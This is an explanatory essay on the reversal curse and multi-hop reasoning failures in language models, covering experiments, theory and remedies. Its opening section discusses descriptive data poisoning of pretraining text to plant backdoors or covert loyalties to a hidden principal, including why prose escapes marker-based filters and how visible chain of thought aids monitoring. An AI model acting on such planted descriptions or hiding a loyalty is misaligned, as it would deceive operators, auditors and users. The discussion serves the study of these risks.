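# The reversal curse and multi-hop failures as limits on what language models learn from descriptions

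## What does a model learn from a description, and why would a poisoner use one?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, from which it picks up facts such as capital cities, birth dates, and which company makes which chatbot. Two of its failures show that it stores these facts in an odd way.

The reversal curse is the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to produce A when prompted with B. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with an invented sentence, "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014". A model with the curse can complete that sentence when given Smith's name, but it cannot supply the name when asked who was mayor of Icardsville in 2014. Models can also fail at two-hop questions, which require chaining two facts. Answering "In which city was Russ's spouse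 born?" requires knowing whom Russ married and where that person was born. A model may have learned both facts and still fail to answer the question.

These failures also matter for security. Anyone can publish text on the web, and developers train models on much of it. An attacker could publish documents that describe how a certain AI behaves, hoping that a model trained on them will behave that way. Whether this would work depends on what a model learns from a description.

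### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training repeats one operation across the whole body of text: take a real passage, check what probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, and nudge the model's weights (the billions of numbers inside the network that determine its output) so that this probability rises. In symbols, training reduces the loss

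L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability that the model gave it on the basis of the earlier tokens alone. Nothing in the formula rewards truth. Nor does it treat sentences about AI as instructions to an AI. As Berglund and colleagues point out, the objective in pretraining is to predict human documents, and accurate statements by the model about itself are no part of it.

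Developers train language models in stages, starting with pretraining, which uses most of the data and computing power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) follow it with midtraining, which continues the same kind of training on higher-quality text and makes up roughly the last tenth of the process. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually through example conversations and then through reinforcement learning, which makes replies more probable if a grader scores them well. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Researchers who study how models learn facts often fine-tune because pretraining takes so much computing power. Each model that Tice and colleagues pretrained took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, and those models are small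 by current standards.

After training, a model's weights stay fixed and new information can reach it only through the prompt, so a fact it uses can come from either the weights or the prompt. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, illustrates the difference with simple relations. If a prompt contains a < b, b < c and the question of whether a < c, the model can read both premises there. If the premises appeared only in training, the prompt contains only the question, and the model has to supply the premises from its weights. It cannot search the training documents, because all it retains of them is their effect on the weights.

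After recalling the facts, the model still has to combine them. It produces each token in a forward pass, a single run of computation through its layers. It can combine the facts through latent reasoning, which happens inside the network with no steps written out before the answer, or through chain of thought, which it writes out first. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) illustrates both with one question: who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born? If told to answer immediately, the model has to get from Swift to 1989, and from 1989 to Camilo José Cela, without writing the year. If it can write out its reasoning, it can put down "1989" first. With the year in its context, it then only has to recall who won that year's prize.

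### Descriptions and demonstrations

Berglund and colleagues invented a chatbot called Pangolin, which answers every question in German. Pangolin's habit is an implanted fact, meaning an invented fact that an experimenter or attacker teaches to a model. (A natural fact is a real one that the model learned from ordinary pretraining text.) They can teach an implanted fact with either a description, such as the sentence "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German", or a demonstration, such as a transcript in which someone asks Pangolin about the weather in English and gets a reply in German.

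A human reader learns much the same thing from a description as from a demonstration, but the two have very different effects in training. Training on the demonstration raises the probability of German words after an English question, which is the behaviour itself. Training on the description, which contains no German text, raises the probability of the English word "German" after "The Pangolin chatbot answers in". If a model has seen only the description and then replies in German when a user addresses it as Pangolin, it has learned the behaviour from a statement of fact.

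Berglund and colleagues call this sophisticated out-of-context reasoning. Let x be a prompt and d a training document, related in a way that takes real understanding of both to see. A model M reasons out of context if d influences its output M(x). They assume that M would not have given the same output without d or another document carrying the same information. The definition excludes the Pangolin case if the prompt contains the instruction to answer in German, because the model is then only following it, or if the training data contained that exact exchange, because the model may then be repeating it from memory. It also excludes chain of thought. Evans uses a broader definition, which covers any conclusion that needs non-trivial reasoning that does not appear in the context, and notes that other definitions exist. They all involve using facts learned in training that do not appear in the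 prompt. It is best to specify separately whether the model may write out its steps, because this makes a large difference.

A model can also recall a description without acting on it. It may complete "Pangolin answers in" with "German" and still reply to Pangolin's users in English. Part of the reason is that the model may not recognize that the description is about itself. Berglund and colleagues illustrate this with an example from analytic philosophy. Brad Pitt wakes with total amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He now knows this fact but won't act on it until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. He lacks what philosophers call self-locating knowledge.

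Developers train a language model to play a character, an assistant with a name and a manner, such as Claude. *Story Imprinting* (2026) studies how text about other characters can change this one. Tice and colleagues begin with the base model, before it has been trained as an assistant. When a prompt opens with "You are an AI assistant", the base model continues with whatever its training text has made probable for such a character. They call the resulting spread of good and bad behaviour the alignment prior. If most writing about AI depicts machines that deceive and seize power, the prior may tilt towards that behaviour, a possibility known as self-fulfilling misalignment. On this account, a description affects behaviour through ordinary text prediction. It changes what the model predicts an AI would do, and the model uses that prediction to write an AI's next words.

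AI developers already use descriptions for this purpose. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they train a model further on many generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, used documents that discuss reward hacking without ever demonstrating it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, explain why demonstrations alone may fall short. Transcripts of an assistant preferring cream cheese to Brie, for example, fit a taste for affordable things and a taste for American things equally well. The transcripts cannot show which taste the model should apply to cars or paintings, but a document that gives the reason for the preference can. Their method therefore uses documents to teach the model what the intended behaviour is and why, and demonstrations to teach it to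 put that behaviour into practice.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that documents suit the teaching of facts because most of a model's knowledge comes from documents, while chats mainly teach it how to use that knowledge. They also warn that the model may memorise the text and recite it perfectly without internalising it.

### Why an attacker might prefer a description

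Data poisoning means planting text in a model's training data to change the model in ways its developer did not intend. What an attacker can plant depends mostly on which stage of training they can reach. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, note that outsiders can poison pretraining data by putting material into public sources. Post-training data is largely private, so poisoning it generally takes an insider, except in cases such as systems that learn from users' ratings.

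Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, assume an outside attacker who can only add documents to the pretraining text. They study backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that stay dormant until a trigger appears in the model's input. They distinguish demonstration-based poisoning, which imitates conversations in which the behaviour occurs, from declaration-based poisoning, which states the rule linking trigger and behaviour in ordinary prose. Descriptive poison is planted training text that describes how an AI behaves, intended to make the trained model behave that way. It is slightly broader than declaration-based poisoning because it need not mention a trigger.

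A poisoner might use such text to give a model a covert loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. This actor, called the principal, might be a state or an executive at an AI company. A related post, *a research agenda for secret loyalties*, sorts these loyalties along two scales. The first runs from loyalties activated only by a password to those that lead the model to look for opportunities in every interaction. The second runs from a single fixed action to whatever the model judges would best serve the principal.

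Descriptions appeal to attackers at the broad end of both scales. An attacker who wants a model to exercise judgment in unforeseen situations cannot write a transcript for each one, and, as with the cheese, any finite set of transcripts leaves open what they have in common. A description can name the principal and the general policy in a sentence. Chat systems also wrap each turn of a conversation in a fixed pattern of markers, which an outsider may not know and which a developer can search for when cleaning web text. Hu and colleagues observe that prose has no such pattern to filter on. However, the prose must still describe the behaviour somewhere, so a filter based on content could detect it.

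The attacker also gives up much control. Banerjee and Aarne compare pretraining poisoning to "spray and pray" because the text may be filtered out, the developer may not select it for training, and it may not have the intended effect even if the model is trained on it. They leave open whether such an indirect method could instil an elaborate loyalty.

### From cue to conduct

Suppose that the text does get through. The model then has to do several things with it, and the harmless Pangolin example is enough to lay them out. Berglund and colleagues add an invented company, Latent AI (the name has nothing to do with latent reasoning). One document contains the fact that Latent AI makes Pangolin. A separate document contains the fact that Pangolin answers in German. A user then addresses the model as Latent AI's assistant and asks, in English, what the weather is like. For the description to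 take effect, a cue in the prompt must call up an identity, the identity must call up a rule, and the rule must produce conduct:

"Latent AI's assistant" → Pangolin → answers in German → a reply in German

With a covert loyalty, the cue would be whatever in the prompt shows which AI the model is supposed to be or what situation it is in. The identity would be the AI that the planted documents describe, and the rule would be that this AI favours the principal. The model has to connect that AI with the character it is playing, just as the amnesiac has to connect the newspaper story with himself.

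A reversal failure can break the chain at the step from the company to the assistant's name. Suppose the training text always puts the name first, as in "Pangolin is the assistant from Latent AI". "Who makes Pangolin?" is then a forward question, because it gives the name and asks for the company. The user's prompt gives the company and requires the name, so it runs in reverse. A model with the reversal curse would answer the forward question correctly but fail to produce the name when given the company. Anyone who checked the implanted fact only in the forward direction would wrongly conclude that it was ready for use. The link from identity to rule can fail in the same way if the text always puts the rule before the name, as in "The chatbot that answers in German is Pangolin". Both failures depend on word order in the training data, since Berglund and colleagues define the curse for a model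 that has seen "A is B" but not the reversed version.

A two-hop failure can occur even when every sentence states its fact in the direction the model needs. The prompt contains neither "Pangolin" nor "German", so the model has to retrieve Pangolin, the unstated bridge entity, and then use it to retrieve the rule. In latent reasoning, it has to do both without writing out any intermediate steps. A model that fails here can still recall each fact separately. It names Pangolin when asked what Latent AI makes and answers "German" when asked about Pangolin's language, but it replies to the weather question in English.

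Chain of thought offers a way around this, since the model can write "Pangolin" and continue from there. The drawback for a covert loyalty is that the reasoning becomes visible, and Berglund and colleagues point out that people could monitor it. Some descriptions don't require multiple steps. If the prompt already contains the name Pangolin, one retrieval is enough. One is also enough for the declarations that Hu and colleagues describe, which put the trigger and action in the same document, so the model doesn't have to recall an identity to connect them.

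The last step, from knowing a rule to following it, can fail for reasons unrelated to either limit. A model may infer "Pangolin answers in German" and be able to repeat it on request, but still answer in English because its post-training rewarded replies in the user's language.

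## If a model is trained on "A is B", does it learn that B is A?

A model trained on "A is B" generally does not learn that B is A. When every training document mentions A before B, a language model learns to produce B from A, but in the cleanest experiments it learns nothing measurable about producing A from B. Researchers have found this with several methods, on models from GPT-3 to one released in 2025. But the failure goes away if the fact is in the prompt, and it depends more on the order of the words than on their logic.

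### Which sentences have a reverse

Only some sentences of the form "A is B" can be reversed, so a fair test of a model uses only those. "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" can be reversed because both halves refer to the same person, and if A = B, then B = A. "Socrates is a man" only puts Socrates in a class, which doesn't imply anything about who any given man is. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) uses the made-up premise "All glon are yomp" in a test of logic. This premise also can't be reversed, so a model that concluded that all yomp are glon would be making a mistake.

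Many other sentences have a valid reverse once the wording changes. In general, if a relation R holds from a to b (aRb), then its inverse R⁻¹ holds from b to a (bR⁻¹a), as Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*. For example, the inverse of "is a type of" is "includes", and the inverse of "is more dangerous than" is "is less dangerous than". Stating the inverse correctly can take some care. "A is the father of B" means that B is A's child, but B is A's son only if B is male.

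Even when a statement can validly be reversed, the reversed question may have more than one correct answer. Suppose a model learns that Anya was born on October 2, 1996. Thousands of other people share her birthday, so even a model that had learned the fact perfectly would give her name a low probability when asked who was born that day. A clean test therefore pairs each name with exactly one description and each description with exactly one name. "Pangolin is the assistant from Latent AI" qualifies if the company makes only one assistant, but "Pangolin answers in German" doesn't, because other chatbots may also answer in German.

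### Invented celebrities

Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland came across the failure while working on *Taken out of context*. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) then named it and tested it directly in *The Reversal Curse*.

The researchers had GPT-4 make up celebrities, each with a name and a unique description, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Because the celebrities were fictitious, the pretraining text could not already contain the facts in either order. The researchers divided the facts at random into three groups of 30. In the first group the name always came first, in the second the description always came first, and in the third each fact appeared in both orders, but in separate documents. They wrote 30 paraphrases of every fact in each order it appeared in, which made 3,600 one-sentence documents. They included the third group only to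 help the model, by giving it evidence that facts of this kind can appear in both orders, and never tested the model on it.

They fine-tuned GPT-3 on all of this and then prompted it with questions and sentence fragments it had not seen. On the description-first facts, the largest version, with 175 billion weights, supplied the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description. When given the name and asked for the description, it scored 0.1%. On the name-first facts, it scored 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. The 50.0% is partly due to the scoring, which required an exact match, because a long description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. The 0.0% is more striking because the model only had to produce a name, which it did almost perfectly for the description-first facts.

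A score of zero could still hide some learning. Training might raise the correct name from one chance in a million to one in a thousand, and the model would still almost never produce it. Berglund and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test on the name-first facts, which looks at the probabilities themselves. Let d be a description, n the correct name and n′ a random name from the training set. If the model had learned anything at all in reverse, then on average

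P(n | d) > P(n′ | d)

They compared the probabilities of the correct name and a random name across ten new prompts for each of the 30 facts, training each of four sizes of GPT-3 three times. None of the 12 runs showed a statistically significant difference. In one run of the largest model, for instance, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for a random one (values closer to zero mean more probable). The correct name was on average slightly less probable than the random one in 11 of the 12 runs, so there was no sign of even a weak effect in the right direction.

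Reverse accuracy stayed at or near zero in all of the researchers' attempts to raise it. They varied the learning rate and batch size, and they repeated the experiment on Meta's Llama models. They enlarged the dataset to 40,000 documents, with 100 facts per group and 100 paraphrases of each. They also tried prompt tuning, which trains an artificial prefix to the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A separate experiment, which reversed instructions instead of facts, gave the same pattern.

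Berglund and colleagues accept that their models, which were trained only to predict text, might have inferred that B is A and still not written it. But the models also failed at prediction. People vary the order in which they put things, so a body of text that contains "A is B" is more likely than chance to contain "B is A" as well. A model that had learned this regularity would give "B is A" a higher probability after training on "A is B", and these models didn't.

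### Real celebrities

In the second experiment, which involved no fine-tuning, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It succeeded 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

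The gap is wider than the difference between the two percentages, because the 33% is a share of only the pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction. The scoring was also generous, since GPT-4 had ten attempts at each question and needed only one correct answer. It had ten attempts because a parent can have several children and the model might name a sibling.

Even so, this is weaker evidence than the first experiment because the researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training data. Its correct answers may not be reversals, since GPT-4 could have learned them directly from web pages that mention a mother and then her famous child. Its failures could also have come from training, if OpenAI trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about individuals and this made it less likely to answer questions about celebrities' relatives. The researchers therefore tested Llama-1 base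 models, which had no such training, and found that they were also much better at naming the parent than the child. This addresses the concern about refusals, but Llama's training text could also be lopsided in ways that nobody measured. The researchers call their conclusions from this experiment tentative. It shows that a well-known model had the gap on real facts, but the case that word order causes the gap depends on the experiment with invented facts.

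### Evidence from other methods

The main weakness of the first experiment is that fine-tuning on a few thousand short sentences is very different from pretraining. Two other groups studied the question in 2023 with methods that don't have this weakness.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) studied pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. Influence functions estimate how much a model's probability for a given completion would change if its training data contained one more copy of a document. The researchers looked for the documents that contributed most to completing "The first President of the United States was" with "George Washington". The top documents consistently contained both the name and a phrase similar to the prompt, with the phrase first.

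They then wrote test sentences about a fictional president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia, and measured the influence of each on a prompt that asks for his name. Sentences that put the office before the name had a strong influence, whatever the exact wording, while those that put the name first had a much weaker one. When the researchers deleted the office from the name-first sentence, its influence hardly changed, so the sentence had contributed only the string "Zorald Pfaff" and not its connection to the office.

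The same effect appeared in translation. When a prompt asked for a Mandarin translation of an English passage, the most influential documents mostly had English followed by Mandarin. The researchers report that swapping the order cut their influence by at least a factor of ten, but in their printed example the drop is closer to a factor of four (from 0.116 to 0.030, with 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone). They caution that influence functions describe small changes around the finished model. A model could in principle learn to generalise across word orders over a full training run without the method detecting it.

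Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) could test that possibility in *Physics of Language Models* because they trained their models from scratch. They generated biographies of 100,000 fictional people. Each opened with the person's name and gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained the models on all the biographies and on reverse questions, with answers, about half of the people. The models therefore saw reverse questions answered for tens of thousands of people. Then they asked the models the same questions about the other half.

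Accuracy at identifying people from their attributes was near zero, even when the question listed all six attributes and asked only for a first name, so shared birthdays are unlikely to explain most of the failure. It stayed near zero when the models were trained on five differently worded biographies of each person with the sentences shuffled. It rose only when Allen-Zhu and Li rewrote the biographies to put some of the attributes before the name, so that the question no longer reversed the order used in training. They also tested GPT-4 on *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence from the novel, it produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. They treat this only as an illustration because GPT-4's training data is unknown.

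Later work has reproduced the result. Lv and colleagues used the invented celebrities and got exactly 0% in reverse from two Llama models. A model trained to fill in blanks did far better, which suggests that the training objective is part of the cause. I think the most demanding replication is in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026).

They trained a small model from scratch on 1,000 invented entities linked by 20 relations, each with its own inverse. The model saw all but 200 of the resulting 40,000 statements, and those 200 were the reverses of facts it had seen only forwards. After ordinary training, it still scored near 0% on them, although it had seen almost every other fact in both directions. Gemma 3, a Google model with four billion weights, also scored near 0% after fine-tuning on three other sets of reversal questions.

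### Where the failure stops

A model can easily reverse a fact that is in its prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 three worked examples, then a celebrity sentence in one order, and asked for it in the other. Every model size scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one. Lampinen and colleagues put the whole celebrity dataset into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which then answered the reverse questions almost perfectly. When they instead fine-tuned the model on the same data, it scored near zero. So the models can do the required logic, but they can't apply it to a fact that exists only in their weights.

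Multiple-choice questions complicate this. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six open models on the name-first and description-first celebrities, then tested them with open questions and with four-option questions, on which guessing would score 25%. The ranges below cover all six models. Open-question scores measure how many words of the right answer appeared in the reply, so a wrong answer can score above zero.

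| Order in training | Open: name given | Open: description given | Four options: name given | Four options: description given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 91.5–97.4% | 0.3–3.9% | 65.3–74.7% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | 4.9–11.1% | 84.6–94.2% | 24.2–28.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

On open-ended questions, models showed the usual reversal curse. When given multiple-choice options, they did equally well in both directions on facts they had read name-first, but no better than guessing on facts they had read description-first. This was true even of questions they could answer almost perfectly without options.

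Lin and colleagues explain this result by a bias towards names. When they asked the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the fact began with a name in at least 70% of cases in every condition. Starting from a name works well if the training facts were name-first, because the model can recall the description for each name on offer and see which one matches. It doesn't help if the facts were description-first, because the model then struggles to recall the description from the name. One model, asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies", confidently attributed it to the wrong man on the list. Training for 20 epochs (passes through the data) instead of three didn't help, and adding multiple-choice questions with answers helped only with the people those questions covered.

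Lin and colleagues argue that models' success on name-first facts shows that they understand that A and B are the same, and that their problem is backward recall. The second claim seems right to me only in a limited sense.

A model can choose correctly among four names by recalling what it learned about each one, without any link from the description back to the name, but the names have to be in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues also limited their fine-tuned model to a fixed set of names, but they compared the names' probabilities without showing the model the list, and it still scored near zero. It always favoured names that had come after a description in training. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found the same split between recall and recognition in 13 more recent models. Nearly all of them recalled fewer answers to reverse questions than to forward ones, but none did worse on reverse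 questions in multiple-choice form.

Another possibility is that models fail because they haven't learned how relations such as "mother" and "son" fit together. The question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son can't settle this, since it changes the relation and the order at once. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated the two. They trained small models from scratch on invented families and friends. For some of the people, the training text gave a relationship in one direction only, such as "A is the father of B". Two questions then pull the explanations apart:

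- "Who is the son of A?" requires the model to know that "son" is the inverse of "father", but it goes from A to B, as the training sentence did.
- "Who is the father of B?" uses the very word from the training sentence, but it goes from B to A.

With suitable amounts of data and training, the models correctly answered over 95% of questions like the one about the son. They did far worse when a question reversed the order used in the training text. The gap was just as large for symmetric relations such as "friend", which use the same word in both directions. It almost disappeared for people's jobs, which the training text stated in both orders. This is good evidence that word order explains the gap, at least in models of this kind. The models were modelled on GPT-2, an early and small language model, and trained on sentences built from a handful of templates about a few relationships. Zhu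 and colleagues did not compare the two orders in a model pretrained on ordinary text.

Lampinen and colleagues found a partial exception to the curse. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on 2,200 short articles describing an invented hierarchy of 110 categories, modelled on real animals and objects but given nonsense names. The model then did somewhat better than chance on reversed facts. The researchers suggest that related facts offered another route. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have been trained on "eagles have wings", and could use that fact to get from eagles to birds without reversing the first sentence. This counts against Allen-Zhu and Li's claim that language models cannot do inverse search at all, since the biographies they used contained no such related facts. But the effect is modest and may depend on the form of the test. Lampinen and colleagues scored the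 model on which of several answers it gave the highest probability. When Coda-Forno and colleagues used the same hierarchy with Gemma 3 and required it to generate the answer, reverse accuracy was again close to zero.

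## Why does training on text teach facts in one direction?

Training on "A is B" requires a model to predict B after A, but never A after B. In the simplest models, the two predictions depend on entirely separate weights. Researchers have tested this explanation by adding the missing prediction to training. Accuracy on reverse questions then improves, in some experiments to 100%, but the model seems to learn a second one-way fact rather than a single fact that works both ways.

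### What the loss rewards

Treat the name and the company in "Pangolin is the assistant from Latent AI" as single tokens, A and B, and ignore the words between them. The loss on this sentence is then

L = −log P(A) − log P(B | A)

The first term of the loss depends on the probability the model assigns to "Pangolin" as the opening of a text, and the second on the probability it assigns to "Latent AI" after "Pangolin". Training raises both probabilities. A reverse question depends on the probability of "Pangolin" after "Latent AI", which isn't in the loss, so training doesn't directly raise it.

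Bayes' rule seems to offer a way out:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) P(A) / P(B)

Training that raises P(B | A) also raises P(A | B), but only if P(A | B) means the probability that a text opened with "Pangolin" (A), given that "Latent AI" (B) came second. Suppose a model opens 1% of its texts with "Pangolin" and gives "Latent AI" a 0.1% chance of coming second, whatever the first word. Training then raises that chance to 90%, but only for texts that open with "Pangolin". Among texts where "Latent AI" comes second, the share that open with "Pangolin" rises from 1% to about 90%.

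A reverse question depends on what the model predicts in different texts, those that open with "Latent AI", and Bayes' rule does not constrain those predictions. To use the 90% figure, someone would have to run the model forward from every possible opening word and compare the results. That is feasible on a multiple-choice question, which lists the names, but on an open question the model has to produce the name directly.

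*The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) states the problem more generally. The probability of a text can be calculated by predicting its tokens one at a time, in any order, and multiplying the probabilities. A text of D tokens has D! such orders, and a model that had learned one consistent distribution over texts would get the same result from all of them. Ordinary training covers only the left-to-right order, so a model can predict perfectly in that order and badly in the others. On this view, the reversal curse is one case of a wider failure that has little to do with logic. A model that has memorised a database of footballers, with each player's name before their statistics, should also struggle to name a player who fits a given set of statistics.

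### A small table of weights

A model with a four-word vocabulary is enough to show how training changes the weights. The model takes one word as input and predicts the next, using a table with a row for each input word and a column for each possible next word. A higher entry makes that column's word more probable. To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each entry in the input word's row, then divides each result by the sum of those results.

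All entries start at zero, so every word has a 25% chance of coming next. The model then trains on "Pangolin" followed by "Latent AI". For this loss, with a step size of 1, one training step adds 1 − p to the entry for the correct word, where p is the probability the model gave it. The step also lowers every other entry in the same row by the probability the model gave to that word. After one step, the table looks like this:

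| Input word | Pangolin | Latent AI | river | teapot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangolin | −0.25 | **0.75** | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Latent AI | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| river | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| teapot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of "Latent AI" after "Pangolin" is now 48%. A second training step raises it to 65%, and further steps bring it arbitrarily close to 100%. The row for "Latent AI" never changes because no word follows it in the training text, so the probability of "Pangolin" after "Latent AI" stays at 25%, a random guess.

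Training on other pairs in both orders doesn't help either. Training on "river teapot" and "teapot river" changes only the rows for those two words, so no number of such pairs teaches the model what follows "Latent AI".

This table is a special case of a model studied in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Real models represent words as vectors that overlap slightly, so an update to one row also changes others. The paper proves that if the vectors are random and have enough dimensions, these changes are too small to matter, and the training loss can fall as low as one likes while the loss on the reversed pair stays high.

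They then analysed a one-layer transformer, the simplest version of the architecture behind current language models. As training continues, the probability of the right answer approaches 1 in the trained direction but never exceeds 1/M in the other, where M is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The proof assumes that each name is a single token and that the relevant weights start at zero.

An experiment with a 24-layer model based on GPT-2 gave the same result. The training data included 140 pairs in both orders and another 60 in one order only. The model's predictions for the missing order of those 60 pairs, averaged over ten runs, were no better than a uniform guess.

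Zhu and colleagues point out that a loss that rewards both directions could also teach nonsense. From "John is tall", a model might learn to write "tall is John". Any model that writes grammatical sentences has to treat the two orders differently, so some asymmetry is desirable.

The theory proves that ordinary training produces the reversal curse in small, idealised models. It is limited because rows in a real network share a great deal, unlike those in the toy table, which share nothing. It leaves open whether other training data could make a larger network fill in the reverse entry by itself. The theory also implies that a remedy should work if it makes the model predict A from B, and that changes that don't do this should have little effect.

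### Training on reversed text

The most direct remedy is to train on every text twice, once as written and once backwards. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) does this, treating the reversed text as a second language that the model learns alongside the first. In a reversed sentence about Tom Cruise's birth, his mother's name comes first and his own last, so the model has to predict his name from hers.

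The method of reversing the text mattered a lot. The first test was an artificial task in which the names were strings of code words. The model saw every fact forwards and half of them backwards, and had to supply the missing backward facts. Ordinary training scored 0%. Reversing the text word by word gave 95.8% for two-word names but only 2.0% for five-word names. Reversing the text while keeping each name intact gave 100% at every name length.

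This is probably because word-by-word reversal also scrambles the names. The model learns what follows "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", while the question contains "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". Token-by-token reversal did even worse on a similar task used by Kitouni and colleagues, scoring 0% with names of only two tokens. Both results fit the explanation based on the training loss, since the model is never trained on the prediction that the question requires.

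Golovneva and colleagues used a software tool to find names and keep them whole when reversing the training text. They also tried cutting the text into random segments and reversing the order of the segments. On the fictitious celebrities from the original reversal experiments, the random-segment method raised a seven-billion-weight Llama-2 model's accuracy at naming a person from a description from 0% to 99.0%. On the harder task of giving a whole description from a name, it raised accuracy from 4.0% to 70.0%. Keeping only names whole achieved just 6.0% on that task, presumably because the words of the description were still in reverse order.

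A repeat of the experiment used invented biographies. Training on reversed biographies raised the model's accuracy at supplying a person's full name from 0% to 99% or more when it was given all six of the person's attributes, but accuracy stayed near zero when it was given only the birth date. In a reversed biography the name comes last, after all six attributes, so the model had practised predicting it from the whole set and never from the birth date alone. The model therefore needed practice not only in predicting the name, but in predicting it from roughly the information that the question would give.

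Reverse training produced much smaller gains when used in pretraining. One model with 1.4 billion weights trained on two trillion tokens of ordinary text, and another of the same size trained on half of that text in both directions. Given ten attempts to name the child of a celebrity's parent, the ordinary model succeeded 3.9% of the time. The best version of reverse training, which kept names whole in 5% of the reversed text, succeeded 10.4% of the time. Neither model had learned much about celebrities, so this is weak evidence about how the method would affect a large model. Reverse training reduced general ability only slightly. The version with random segments averaged 48.8% on standard benchmarks, compared with 49.4% for ordinary training with the same computing power.

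### Filling in blanks

Another remedy keeps the text in its original order and changes what the model has to predict. In masked training, the developer hides some of the tokens and the model fills them in using the words on both sides. If the name in the Pangolin sentence is hidden, the model has to predict it from the company. In the toy table, this would raise the entry for "Pangolin" in the row for "Latent AI", which ordinary training leaves at zero.

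Kitouni and colleagues compared several training objectives on pairs of two-token names. They found that letting a model use the text on both sides of a hidden token was not enough for it to learn the pairs well. A model trained with a fixed share of tokens hidden scored 21% forwards and 22% backwards, so it had no reversal gap but did poorly in both directions. They suggest two reasons. When a name is longer than the hidden stretch, the model can guess the rest from the part still visible. The model is also never trained to write long passages, because most of the text is always visible. When they varied the hidden share at random between none and all of the text, the model scored 100% in both directions.

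They also checked whether this remedy makes models reverse statements that may not hold in reverse, such as "Alice likes Bob". They used chains in which A points to B and B points to C, so that a model that assumed every relation was symmetric would confuse A with C. The model with random masking made no such errors. A model trained on text with the names swapped and nothing to mark the swap confused them 44% of the time. Adding simple markers around the swapped text reduced the error rate to zero.

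Results on more realistic data were weaker. With invented biographies, random masking raised accuracy at naming the person born on a given date from 0% to 68%, but the model took many times longer to learn reverse answers than forward ones. With Wikipedia passages, a small model trained with random masking correctly answered 7.9% of reverse questions and 11% of forward ones, compared with 4.3% and 14% for ordinary training. The gap between the two directions narrowed, mainly because both models did badly.

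Diffusion language models use the same kind of training on a large scale. They start with a fully hidden text and fill it in over several steps, in any order. Their reversal curse is weaker, and the usual explanation is that they practise predicting words from the text on both sides. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that this explanation is incomplete. Hiding the name in the training sentence gives "___ is the assistant from Latent AI", with the blank before the company. The reverse question is more like "Latent AI's assistant is ___", with the blank after the company. The usual explanation doesn't show why practice on the first should help with the second.

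They answer that the model stores the link from company to name separately from the words' positions. In a transformer, one word's influence on another is the product of how strongly the model attends to the word and what the word contributes once the model attends to it. In many current models, position affects only the attention. "Latent AI" therefore contributes the same amount towards predicting "Pangolin" whether it comes before or after the blank, and training strengthens that contribution in both cases. This helps the model answer the reverse question as long as it still attends to the company from the new position.

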